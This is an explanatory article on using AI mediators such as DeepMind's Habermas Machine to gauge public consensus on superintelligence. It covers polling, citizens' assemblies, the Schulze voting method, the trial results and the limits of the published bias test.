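# AI-mediated deliberation and public consensus on superintelligence

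## Why would anyone use AI to find out what the public thinks about superintelligence?

In AI-mediated deliberation, AI systems help a group of people work out what they can agree on. Participants write or speak their opinions, and the software sorts or summarises those opinions, or drafts a text for the group to endorse. Researchers have mostly tried such tools on ordinary policy questions, such as whether to lower the voting age. Superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a much harder subject. Several companies intend to build it, and there is no agreed way to ask the public whether they should.

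That gap became a practical problem in October 2025, when more than a thousand scientists, politicians and celebrities signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement now has more than 71,000 signatures.

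Scientists can argue about the first condition in journals and at conferences, but there is no similar forum for the second, strong public buy-in. The signatories didn't say how much support counts as "strong" or whether "public" means one country or all of them, and they proposed no method for measuring buy-in. It might mean a majority in a poll, a referendum victory, or the endorsement of a few hundred people who had studied the matter for a month, and these measures could give different results.

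### What a poll, a referendum and an assembly each measure

The institute released a poll by the firm Bryson Gillette together with the Statement. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults and found that 64% were "not bought in" to superhuman AI, the poll's term for roughly the same thing as superintelligence. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that this figure combines 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34% who thought development should wait for confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. The second group would therefore accept development if those conditions were met.

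A poll measures how a representative sample responds to particular wording on a particular day. In this poll, respondents first read about half a page on superhuman AI, including the contested claim that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. When they then rated reasons for and against building it, 67% thought that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to build it, and 66% thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to. But people answering a questionnaire don't meet anyone who weighed the same two reasons differently.

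Poll results depend as much on the alternatives offered as on the wording. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely US voters about a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's. The ban won 63% to 17% against no regulation but lost 66% to 21% against mandatory safety standards. Three months later, Data for Progress asked likely voters about a proposed law that would temporarily pause advanced AI and permanently prohibit superintelligence, and 68% supported it, according to Common Dreams. That is more than double the 30% who had chosen "never" a year earlier, though the later question bundled two measures and offered only support or opposition. In the same month, another poll found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI altogether.

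The two results are compatible because the question behind CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) was about AI in general, while the proposed law is specifically about superintelligence.

A referendum usually decides something, which a poll does not, but it counts only the votes of those who turn out, on one proposition that somebody has already drafted. The 64% illustrates how much the result would depend on the drafting. A proposition to prohibit superintelligence until people can control it could draw on both groups of sceptics, while a proposition to prohibit it for ever would start from the 30%. These figures are rough guides at best, because adults answering a survey are not voters at the end of a campaign, but whoever writes the ballot paper has considerable influence over which position wins a majority.

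A citizens' assembly is a group of residents chosen by stratified lottery to learn about, discuss and advise on a public question. In a stratified lottery, organisers adjust the random draw so that the members resemble the population in characteristics such as age, sex, region and education. The members then deliberate, which means they exchange reasons and information before they judge the question. If the process works, it produces considered judgments, the views that people hold after learning about a question and weighing other people's reasons. In *Deliberative Democracy*, the political scientist James Fishkin sets a demanding standard for this process, which requires good information, discussion in good faith and a balanced account of the competing arguments.

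People's considered judgments can differ greatly from their poll answers. In 2011 a random sample of Japanese citizens spent a weekend discussing a plan to move the state pension into private accounts. Support fell from 69% to 29% once people had thought about carrying the investment risk themselves.

The American poll can't settle whether views on superintelligence would move as far, or in which direction. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on their knowledge of what current AI can do, and 79% of the high scorers thought possible extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, against 48% of the low scorers. But the high scorers were also older and more often college-educated, so the gap may reflect age and education rather than knowledge. To separate these effects, someone would have to poll the same people before and after they learned about the subject.

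The three methods also differ in legitimacy, which is whether a decision process gives people who dislike the outcome a reason to accept it. An opinion poll gives them no particular reason. A referendum may give them one, because their votes counted the same as everyone else's. An assembly would have to give them a different reason, which is that people like them took part and heard their side argued well.

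### Three meanings of consensus

People who promote these tools often promise consensus, and the word covers at least three things.

Consensus can mean that everyone holds the same view. The signatories ask roughly this of scientists, most of whom would have to believe that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". It can also mean that everyone accepts a text. Suppose a group endorses the sentence "No company should build superintelligence until independent scientists confirm that people can control it." One member signs because she thinks such confirmation will never come, and another because he expects it within five years and looks forward to the result. They agree on the sentence and on what to do next year, but disagree about nearly everything else. Lastly, consensus can mean that everyone accepts the procedure. A member who wants to build superintelligence at once may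 lose the vote and still think that the organisers treated him fairly and that the result should stand.

The 64% figure shows how easily the different meanings of "consensus" can be confused. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes that result as a "strong consensus", but it is not a consensus in any of the three senses. About a third of the sample did not share the view, and those who did had neither discussed a text nor agreed to a procedure. The same summary reports that only 5% of adults support the status quo, a figure that Fortune (2025) repeated. But the 5% covers only those who wanted development "as quickly as possible". Adding those content with normal business processes brings the share to 16% for superhuman AI.

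### Why assemblies are hard to scale

Fishkin's trilemma explains why it is difficult to hold more assemblies, or bigger ones, even if they produce the best-informed answer. He identifies three things people want from a democratic process: political equality (everyone's voice counts the same), participation (as many people as possible take part) and deliberation (they think the question through). He claims that existing institutions tend to deliver two at the expense of the third.

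In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) give an example of each pairing of equality, participation and deliberation. A mass vote provides equality and participation, but one ballot among millions changes so little that a busy person has little reason to study the question. An open online forum can offer participation and some deliberation, but not equality, because organised groups and people with spare time dominate it. In a deliberative poll, which Fishkin designed, a random sample answers a questionnaire before and after discussion. This provides equality and deliberation but leaves nearly everyone out.

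Deliberation with human moderators is hard to scale to a whole country. A writer in Democracy Journal described the task as going from 500 people to 300 million, which would take 600,000 events of 500 people each. Discussion groups of ten would require moderators for 30 million groups. At one event a week, the process would take about 11,500 years.

A random sample of 500 people can estimate a population's opinion to within about four or five percentage points, whether the population is three million or 300 million, so a statistician might see no need for a larger deliberation. But when the sample deliberates, the result estimates what the population would think if everyone had deliberated. The rest of the population still holds whatever views it held before, and the organisers are asking it to trust the judgment of strangers about a technology that some experts think could kill them all.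 That may be acceptable for a question about bus routes, but it seems a weak basis for "strong public buy-in" to superintelligence.

Reading is the other bottleneck, and the one that AI might remove. If each participant writes 150 words, a member of a table of ten can read everyone else's contribution in about six minutes. With 1,000 participants, there would be 150,000 words, or ten hours of steady reading, and no human mediator could draft a fair compromise from them in an evening. A language model can process that much text quickly. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would draft a statement for each table, then look for agreement within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. That makes 111 drafting jobs, each small enough for a person to check, and a resident could trace what happened to her own table's statement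 at each later stage.

This is still a proposal, and the experiments that prompted it used groups of at most five people. Software can take over much of the reading and drafting, but each participant still needs hours to learn what superintelligence might be and decide whether to change their mind about it. Without that time, a system that combined the views of 300 million people would only be collecting first impressions, as an opinion poll does.

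### Four kinds of tool

"AI for deliberation" covers software that does quite different jobs.

Some systems write a group statement, a text meant to be one that all members can endorse. The best-studied of these systems, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, drafts many candidate statements and predicts how each participant would rank them. Such a system is an AI mediator in the full sense because it collects the group's views and guides its members towards agreement. It produces the second kind of consensus, acceptance of a text.

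Others, such as Polis and the similar platform Remesh, map opinions. Participants submit short statements and react to one another's, mostly by voting, and the software groups people who respond alike. Organisers can then see where the groups disagree and which statements have support across them. Tessler and colleagues criticise this approach because votes on separate statements reveal little of the reasoning behind them. Two people may agree that governments should delay superintelligence for opposite reasons, and the software would still group them together.

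A third group of tools summarises submissions. Talk to the City, for instance, turns free-text answers or transcripts into a report on their themes. A ministry with 40,000 responses to a consultation on AI could use such a tool without needing the respondents to agree. But the report may leave out an unusual argument that appears only once, and such an argument may be the most important one when the technology is new.

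Finally, some tools facilitate live discussion. They divide speaking time, prompt quiet members and keep the conversation on topic. A Stanford team has built an automated moderator of this sort for small video groups. Other tools answer participants' factual questions during the discussion. Live discussion tools come closest to deliberation as defined above, because people hear each other's reasons directly. They also affect opinions while people are still forming them. Tessler and colleagues warn that one-to-one coaching in particular risks manipulation.

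An exercise on superintelligence would probably need more than one of these. A map could show whether people who want a permanent ban and people who want a delay form separate groups, a facilitated discussion could test whether people in either group change their minds, and a drafting tool could help find a sentence that both groups would sign.

### Who builds the mediator

The central difficulty is that the companies best able to build these mediators also want to build superintelligence. Handling thousands of opinions well takes a capable language model, and a handful of companies make the most capable ones. Tessler and ten co-authors all list Google DeepMind as an affiliation on their paper. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) describes Meta's public deliberations with Stanford and Anthropic's efforts to get public input on the principles for its models. Rose worked on Meta's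 programme. The Future of Life Institute counts Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies racing towards expert-level or superhuman AI. Each has a great deal to gain or lose from what the public decides, and a mediator can tilt a group statement through a choice of emphasis that no participant would notice. None of this shows that any company has done so, and a campaigning nonprofit that sponsors a poll also has a preferred answer. But in September 2026, 74% of American adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many of them would have to accept a verdict on superintelligence that those leaders' products had helped to write.

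## How does the Habermas Machine turn private opinions into a group statement?

The Habermas Machine is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes it as a caucus mediator. Each participant deals privately with the machine instead of deliberating directly with the others, much as the two sides in a pay dispute might sit in separate rooms while a mediator walks between them.

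### From first opinion to final choice

A group usually has five members and spends about 15 minutes on a question. The researchers first ask how much each member agrees with a one-line position, such as "we should lower the voting age to 16", so they can see later whether anyone has changed their view. Each member then has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. Most people give a position and a reason for it, and the average opinion is 65 words long.

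The machine uses these opinions to draft several group statements, normally four according to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong. Members rate how strongly they endorse each statement and how well argued it is, then rank the statements in order of agreement. Each member then writes a private critique of the winning statement. The machine drafts revised statements from the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement, and members rate and rank these too. They then choose between the original winner and the top revision. The researchers tell members that an algorithm wrote the statements.

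The explainer reproduces a session on compulsory voting. The first winning statement mostly opposed compulsion and proposed that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, an idea no participant had mentioned. The critiques led to only minor changes. By the end, four of the five participants opposed fining people who don't vote, while the fifth still disagreed and had stopped taking part.

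The ratings matter as much as the rankings because a ranking produces a winner even if everybody dislikes all four statements. The final choice between two texts has the same weakness. A sponsor who publishes the winning statement without its endorsement ratings leaves out the evidence that the group agreed with it.

### How the two models learned from participants

The machine consists of two versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, that the researchers fine-tuned (trained further on examples of a particular task). The generator, which has 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), drafts the statements. The personalised reward model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, predicts how a particular participant would rank those drafts.

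The training data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions. To train the generator, the researchers kept the drafts that participants rated as high quality and adjusted the model to produce more like them. According to the explainer, they did this three times with new participants and kept drafts whose average rating was above 5 on a seven-point scale.

The Habermas Machine's developers selected for quality rather than agreement, a choice carried over from the machine's predecessor. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) explains that the aim was for the generator to keep producing drafts with different stances, so that a later step could pick the one that best suited the group.

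That later step depends on the reward model, which takes the question, one person's opinion (plus her critique in the second round) and one draft, and outputs a single score. Everyone shares the same model, although it is called "personalised", and its only information about each person is the few sentences she wrote. Suppose she writes 65 words about superintelligence, all of them about jobs. To predict how she would rank a statement about human extinction, the model has to rely on patterns it learned from other people.

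The researchers trained the reward model on the participants' rankings. Someone who ranks four statements has in effect made six comparisons between pairs. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, links each comparison to the scores s₁ and s₂ of the two statements:

probability that she prefers statement 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(s₂ − s₁))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the model so that its scores make people's actual choices as probable as possible. After training, this small model predicted participants' rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer general-purpose model that the researchers had not fine-tuned for the task.

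An average can still hide errors that affect particular people. Tessler and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that such a model may misread those who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. The machine would then cast the wrong vote on their behalf. The paper suggests letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings, which seems a sensible minimum for any public use.

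### The simulated election

To produce one statement, the generator drafts 16 candidates. The reward model scores every candidate for every member, producing 80 scores for a group of five. The software turns each member's scores into a predicted ranking, counts the five rankings as votes, and returns the winner. It repeats this process for each statement the group sees. If the group will vote on four statements, the system therefore generates 64 drafts and uses the predicted rankings to eliminate 60 before anyone reads any of them.

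Both the simulated election and the real one use the Schulze method, a way of counting ranked ballots. The count, as defined in *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018), begins by comparing every pair of statements to see how many people prefer each one to the other. If one statement beats all the others in these head-to-head contests, it wins.

Sometimes no statement beats every other one in head-to-head comparisons. Suppose seven people rank three statements, with three people choosing X>Y>Z, two choosing Y>Z>X and two choosing Z>X>Y. X beats Y by 5 to 2 and Y beats Z by 5 to 2, but Z beats X by 4 to 3, so each statement loses to one of the others.

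The Schulze method resolves this by also counting indirect victories. X beats Y and Y beats Z, so X has a path to Z. A path is only as strong as its weakest link, and five people support each link here, so the path has strength 5. Z's strongest path back to X is its direct win, with strength 4, so X ranks above Z. X also wins the election, because it beats Y with strength 5 and Y's only path back to X depends on Z's win over X, which has strength 4.

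The researchers chose a voting method with a property called independence of clones. Clones are candidates so alike that every voter ranks them next to each other. A generator that drafts 16 statements from the same five opinions will probably produce some. Suppose three people want to delay superintelligence and two want to go ahead. If the ballot has three versions of "delay" and each person votes only for a favourite, the three supporters of delay might each pick a different version, and "go ahead" would win with two votes.

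Under a points system, clones can have the opposite effect. For example, three people might prefer "go ahead" and two might prefer "delay". With one statement on each side and one point for each first place, "go ahead" wins by 3 to 2. Suppose there is also a copy of "delay" that everybody ranks just below the original, and first place now earns two points and second place one. "Go ahead" gets six points and the original "delay" gets seven, so the duplicate reverses the result. Under the Schulze method, "go ahead" still wins because it beats each version of "delay" by 3 to 2.

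The method is also monotone, meaning that moving a statement up a ballot can't cause it to lose. *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024) describes the method as one of very few voting rules that are both monotone and independent of clones.

### When the generator leaves out a compromise

Independence of clones makes surplus statements harmless. It does nothing about missing ones. Suppose a group of five is considering three statements on superintelligence:

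- A: Companies may build it under existing law.
- B: No company should build it until independent scientists confirm that people can control it.
- C: Nobody should ever build it.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 1 | B | A | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |

B wins under the Schulze method because it beats both A and C by 3 to 2, even though only one person puts it first. The two supporters of C prefer B to A, and the two supporters of A prefer B to C.

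If the generator never proposes B, the group can choose only between A and C. The person who wanted B prefers A to C, so A wins by 3 to 2. The group's statement now endorses building superintelligence under existing law, although three of its five members would rather have made companies wait. The result changed because B was not a candidate, since no one changed their mind and everyone's preferences counted equally both times.

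The person in the middle decides the outcome when B is left out. If she had preferred C to A, the result would have been a permanent ban, again by 3 to 2.

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that the Habermas Machine has no special mechanism for producing a diverse or representative set of candidate statements. They only prevented the generator from offering exactly the same statement more than once, so sixteen drafts could express just two positions in different words. Other researchers have worked on choosing statements that represent a group more proportionally, but the Habermas Machine trials did not use such a method.

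The critique round partly remedies this. Once A has won, any member can write that she would prefer to wait for scientific confirmation, and the generator can use her critique in the next set of drafts. But she has to think of B herself while responding to A, and the members most unhappy with A may simply repeat that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The generator may also produce B without being prompted, as it did in the session on compulsory voting, where it introduced the idea of encouraging turnout. Participants can't rank a statement they never see, so it is harder to say how often the generator misses a compromise that a majority would have preferred.

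### What each way of counting values

The 2022 system of Bakker and colleagues worked in much the same way up to the final step. It drafted 16 candidates and predicted how much each participant would agree with each one. It did not turn the predictions into ballots, though. It combined the scores with a social welfare function, a formula from economics that converts several people's wellbeing, or in this case their agreement, into one number for the group:

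W = ((u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the predicted agreement scores of the n participants, and α sets how much the formula penalises inequality between the scores. At α = 0 it gives the average score, which is the utilitarian rule. As α grows without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. This is the Rawlsian rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for arrangements that are best for the worst-off. At α = 1 the researchers use the Bernoulli–Nash rule, which multiplies the scores together and takes the nth root.

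Suppose four people would rate their agreement with statement P at 7 out of 7 and a fifth would rate it at 1, while all five would rate their agreement with statement Q at 5.

| Rule | What it compares | P | Q | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian | Average agreement | 5.8 | 5.0 | P |
| Bernoulli–Nash | Product of scores (nth root) | 4.7 | 5.0 | Q |
| Rawlsian | Lowest agreement | 1 | 5 | Q |
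| Schulze | People who prefer it | 4 | 1 | P |

Each rule reflects a value judgment about how much the fifth person's objection should count. Under the utilitarian rule, the enthusiasm of the other four can compensate for it. The Rawlsian rule counts only the least satisfied person, which protects her but would also give great influence to one person who rejects almost everything. Under the Bernoulli–Nash rule, gains can still offset losses, but a loss counts for more when it falls on someone whose agreement is already low.

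The Schulze method ignores the strength of preferences. If four people mildly prefer P and one strongly prefers Q, P wins. The method can also work against an enthusiastic minority. Suppose three people would rate their agreement with a statement R at 4 and two would rate it at 7. R's average of 5.2 beats Q's 5.0 under the utilitarian rule, but Q beats R by 3 to 2 in a head-to-head vote. Participants should know that ignoring intensity is a choice, and a serious one for superintelligence, where one member may think a statement risks everybody's life while the others may only find it convenient.

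There is still a good argument for using ranked ballots. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues point out that welfare functions assume strength of feeling can be compared between people. That assumption is questionable, and relying on it lets people gain influence by exaggerating. Ranked ballots record only the order of preferences, so overstating how much one dislikes a second choice doesn't help if the order stays the same. A participant could still write a more extreme opinion in the hope of shifting her predicted ranking.

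The choice of welfare function made little difference. Bakker and colleagues selected statements under the utilitarian, Bernoulli–Nash and Rawlsian rules and asked groups to rate them. Matching the rule to the goal did not reliably improve the results. The only clear difference was that the utilitarian rule did better than the Rawlsian one at pleasing the least satisfied member, which is the Rawlsian rule's goal. Bakker and colleagues suggest that the utilitarian rule already raised agreement among dissenters. The result would also be expected if the 16 candidates resembled each other, because a rule can't select a statement that protects the minority if the generator hasn't drafted one.

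Another of their experiments tested whether the statements depended on the group's opinions. The researchers silently left out one or two of a group's five opinions, then asked all five members to rate the result. The excluded members agreed with it 0.47 points less on a seven-point scale, with no clear difference in how they rated its quality. So the system was responding to what people wrote, not just producing generally agreeable text. But half a point is too small for any one participant to notice, and she couldn't tell from a well-written statement that her opinion had never reached the generator.

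### What the machine does not do

The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts. Its reward model predicts agreement, so a false claim that all five group members believe could improve a statement's chances in the simulated election. Tessler and colleagues accept that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed group statement. They also note that the machine can't moderate a discussion or keep it on topic.

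The Habermas Machine doesn't give participants evidence. Even when the researchers ran a virtual citizens' assembly, they left out the fact-finding and expert testimony that such assemblies normally include. In the 2022 study, participants were told not to look anything up, and the software stopped them from pasting text into their opinions. That may be tolerable for a question about speed limits, since most people have experience of roads, but few have comparable experience of superintelligence. A group could go from opinions written in five minutes to an endorsed statement in a quarter of an hour without learning anything about the technology beyond what its members already believed, and the result would be hard to call a considered judgment. The researchers say that any real use of the machine should be part of a larger deliberative process.

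Participants also don't talk to each other. Privacy helps because nobody has to please the group or compete with its loudest member. But participants can't question one another or build the trust that comes from meeting in person, and they see each other's reasons only through the machine's drafts.

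## What did the Habermas Machine trials show?

Tessler and colleagues ran seven experiments in 2023 to see whether the Habermas Machine helped people agree, and they registered their sample sizes and main analyses in advance. The 5,734 UK participants include the 2,473 people who supplied the training data, so fewer than 5,734 people tested the machine. The researchers recruited most participants through an online crowdsourcing platform, and selected only the 200 members of a virtual citizens' assembly to match the population. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI tools for deliberation, wrongly describes all 5,734 as a representative sample.

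### Against human mediators

To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 439 participants in 75 groups of nominally six. They randomly picked one member of each group as mediator, trained that person to write group statements, and offered a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The bonuses could raise the mediator's pay by about half. In each of four rounds, the other members compared a statement by the mediator with one by the machine. They preferred the machine's 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

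The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected how participants rated them. Participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 people found them clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. But the panel saw no clear difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The paper's one-page summary nonetheless lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages.

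In this experiment, the machine modestly outperformed briefly trained members of the public at writing first drafts. Amateur mediators are a fairly weak comparison, and there was no critique phase, so nobody could revise a draft after hearing objections, which is much of a professional mediator's work. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed, since the machine took seconds to write a statement and the human mediators took several minutes.

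The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggested in a letter to Science that participants may have rated the machine highly because it seemed objective. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, they think this trust may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method. An experiment could test the idea by telling some people that a machine wrote a statement and others that a person wrote the same statement.

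### Did the critiques improve the statements?

Most of the other results come from three main cohorts, in which 1,692 people in 349 groups completed 1,047 rounds. The researchers used these cohorts to test the system with parts removed and on topics absent from its training. Tessler and colleagues (2026) report that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups strongly endorsed, so the accuracy of the predicted rankings is especially important.

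At the end of each round, members preferred the revised statement to the initial winner 64% to 68% of the time, depending on the cohort. They may have favored the revision because they had just written critiques, and people tend to value things they have worked on. To test this, the researchers recruited another 245 people in 50 groups and asked all of them to write critiques. These participants then ranked statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. They ranked that version's statements higher, even after the researchers controlled for length. The critiques therefore improved the text, and a dissenter who wrote one had a real chance of changing it.

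### How far opinions moved

People can endorse a statement without changing their minds, so the researchers measured changes of mind using the positions participants reported before and after the full set of rounds. From these positions they calculated a group agreement index, the percentage of members on one side minus the percentage on the other. A group of five scores 20 if it splits three to two, 60 if it splits four to one, and 100 if everyone is on the same side.

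The index rose by about 8 points on average (8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three cohorts). One person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points to a group's score, so the average rise is equivalent to one such move in every five groups. In the first cohort, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Members who slightly agreed with a position counted as being on the same side as those who strongly agreed.

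Participants reported no change of view in 60.3% of rounds. In 30.1% they said they had moved closer to the group's opinion, and in 4.6% that they had moved in some other way. Yet in 66.6% of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. The 60.3% and 66.6% must overlap in at least 27% of rounds, in which participants reported no change of view but still preferred the group's wording. The machine may have expressed some people's opinions better than they had in five minutes.

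To test whether reading other people's opinions was enough to bring groups together, the researchers recruited 372 people in 75 groups who rated one another's opinions but never saw a group statement. Agreement in these groups didn't change. The comparison is imperfect because these participants also skipped the critique phase and so did less work. But the groups with human mediators skipped it too, and in rounds that the human mediator won, their opinions converged about as much as with the AI. *habermas machine*, the LessWrong explainer, likewise reports that human mediators raised group agreement about as much as the AI did.

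That suggests the benefit comes from caucus mediation, whether a person or an AI does the drafting. People seem to shift their positions when offered a text that takes account of everyone's opinion. On this evidence, the AI's contribution is to make such texts quick and cheap to produce.

None of the experiments compared the machine with five people talking to each other. An article in Communications of the ACM criticises the researchers for measuring agreement and endorsement while leaving out social factors such as mutual respect. But participants reported a good experience in surveys after the sessions. They usually felt that they had affected the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

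### More weight for minorities, more members for majorities

About 77% of the rounds in the main cohorts began with some disagreement, so Tessler and colleagues could check how the machine treated the minority. They used a sentence encoder, software that converts texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question, they encoded one sentence agreeing with the position and one disagreeing, and drew a line between the two. They could then score any other text by where it fell along that line.

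The method is informative but noisy. The scores for participants' written opinions had a correlation of 0.64 with the positions they reported, which means the scores account for about 41% of the variation. Group statements fell within the range of their members' opinions 96% of the time. The researchers then estimated how much weight, w, each side's opinions had in the statement. In simplified form:

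statement score = w × minority score + (1 − w) × majority score

Minorities made up 29% of group members on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised ones. The researchers think the initial statement appeals to the majority and prompts critiques from the minority, which pull the revision towards the minority's view.

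The minority gained influence over the wording, but opinions tended to move toward the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the cohort, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. If people changed sides at random, majorities would shrink more often than they grew, because they have more members to lose.

Participants who moved towards the majority may have heard better arguments, or they may have conformed after learning that they were outnumbered. The researchers checked whether groups that saw more majority-leaning statements moved further towards the majority, and found no relationship. This is evidence against the idea that repetition wore people down. It doesn't exclude conformity, because a dissenter can learn where everyone else stands from a single statement.

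### The virtual citizens' assembly

For the last experiment, the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that recruits members for citizens' assemblies, helped find a group of 200 people that matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether opinions in separate groups shifted in the same direction.

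Participants endorsed the statements about as strongly as the crowdsourced cohorts had, and group agreement rose again. The groups shifted in a common direction on five of the nine questions:

| Position | Share agreeing before | Share agreeing after | P-value for change in ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reduce the prison population | 60% | 75% | below 0.001 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% | below 0.001 |
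| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | below 0.05 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | below 0.05 |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | below 0.05 |

A P-value is the probability of seeing a change at least as large as the one observed if nothing had really changed. With nine questions, there is a fair chance that at least one P-value would fall below 0.05 by luck. The results for prisons and asylum are much harder to attribute to luck, although the researchers present the whole analysis as exploratory. Opposition to universal free childcare rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant.

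Views on Brexit didn't move at all. When an audience member at a 2025 talk asked Tessler and his co-author Michiel Bakker about deeply polarised subjects, Tessler replied that entrenched issues had remained largely unaffected, according to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025). Views on superintelligence might be easier to change, whether by good arguments or by a slanted mediator, because fewer people have settled opinions about it.

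### What the bias test can detect

Four of the five shifts, all except the one on national pride, were toward positions usually associated with the British left. Good arguments could explain this, but so could a political leaning the language model picked up in training.

Tessler and colleagues tested for such a leaning. For each group and question, they took the median of the members' own opinions on the encoder's scale and calculated the share of group statements that fell on the "agree" side of it. They then asked whether a higher share predicted that more members would move towards agreement:

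share of members who moved = a + b × share of statements on the "agree" side

The estimate for b was 0.11, with a standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) of 0.07 and a P-value of 0.152. By the usual standard, this is not evidence of a relationship. The result counts against a strong version of the worry, that groups given more slanted statements reliably shifted much further than others.

The estimate is imprecise, though, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.25. If both quantities are simple proportions, a group whose statements all leaned towards "agree" could have had up to 25 percentage points more of its members move that way than a group whose statements all leaned against. That comparison is between extremes, but 25 points is large next to the shifts on prisons and asylum, which were 15 and 12 points. The encoder's noise adds to the problem, because random error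 in measuring the slant tends to push the estimate of b towards zero.

A slant common to every group would be even harder to find. Suppose 80% of the statements in every group leaned towards "agree", and this persuaded one member of each group. The groups would not differ in slant, so b could not be estimated. The effect would appear in the constant a, together with any change that came from participants' own reasons. Real groups would vary somewhat around 80%, but b would reflect only that variation. The average slant across all groups would be a better guide, because an unbiased machine should produce roughly equal numbers of statements on each side of the median. The published test does not address that average.

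The encoder also measures only how far a text leans towards one answer, so a statement could fall exactly on the median while giving one side's best argument and the other side's weakest. In a statement about superintelligence, for example, the machine could describe extinction as a remote possibility and medical progress as a likely benefit without taking a position on a ban.

The researchers write in the paper's summary that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI", which is a stronger claim than this test can support. Tessler and colleagues are more careful in their 2026 paper, where they accept that it is difficult to ensure that the model's errors don't subtly bias its output. *habermas machine* calls this kind of analysis "pretty ad hoc", but recognises that some way to demonstrate neutrality would be important in high-stakes uses.

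### What the researchers did not test

Tessler and colleagues warn that optimising for endorsement in groups much larger than five could produce short, bland statements. They also ask whether people would still take part in good faith if the result had political consequences. Participants in the trials were paid for their time and no policy depended on what they wrote, so they had little reason to misrepresent their opinions. A company or campaign group with a stake in the law on superintelligence would have a strong reason to misrepresent theirs.

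The virtual assembly heard no experts, and the closest of its nine questions to AI was about the value of the internet. The researchers also vetted their questions to avoid provoking offensive comments, which may have removed some of the angriest disputes. They measured opinions immediately after the sessions, so the results don't show whether the changes in opinion lasted. Tessler himself called the approach "minimally deliberative" in the talk that The GovLab reported.

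### Replications and newer trials

As of October 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the main results. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a new analysis of the original data. It is not fully independent, because Bakker, who helped lead the original study, is a co-author.

They examined the suspicion that people endorse machine-written compromises because the texts are vague. They measured a text's ambiguity by how much people disagree about what it would permit in particular cases. For example, a statement might allow companies to build superintelligence "once it is safe", and one case could be a company whose system passed a government audit although half the scientists consulted objected. If x is the average judgment of whether the statement permits this, from 0 (no) to 1 (yes), the disagreement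 score is 4x(1 − x). An even split scores 1, while a 90–10 split scores 0.36. The statement's ambiguity is its average score over many cases.

Dong and colleagues applied this to statements on eight topics, using only groups that began with people on both sides. The more ambiguous statements drew fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more neutral or "slightly agree" ones, while the share who disagreed barely changed. Vagueness seems to have reduced enthusiasm without winning over opponents. This is mildly reassuring about the Habermas Machine, but language models, not people, judged the cases. In a separate test on university speech policies, the models' scores correlated only moderately (0.48) with those of real people, and the researchers did not check the models against people on the Habermas Machine statements.

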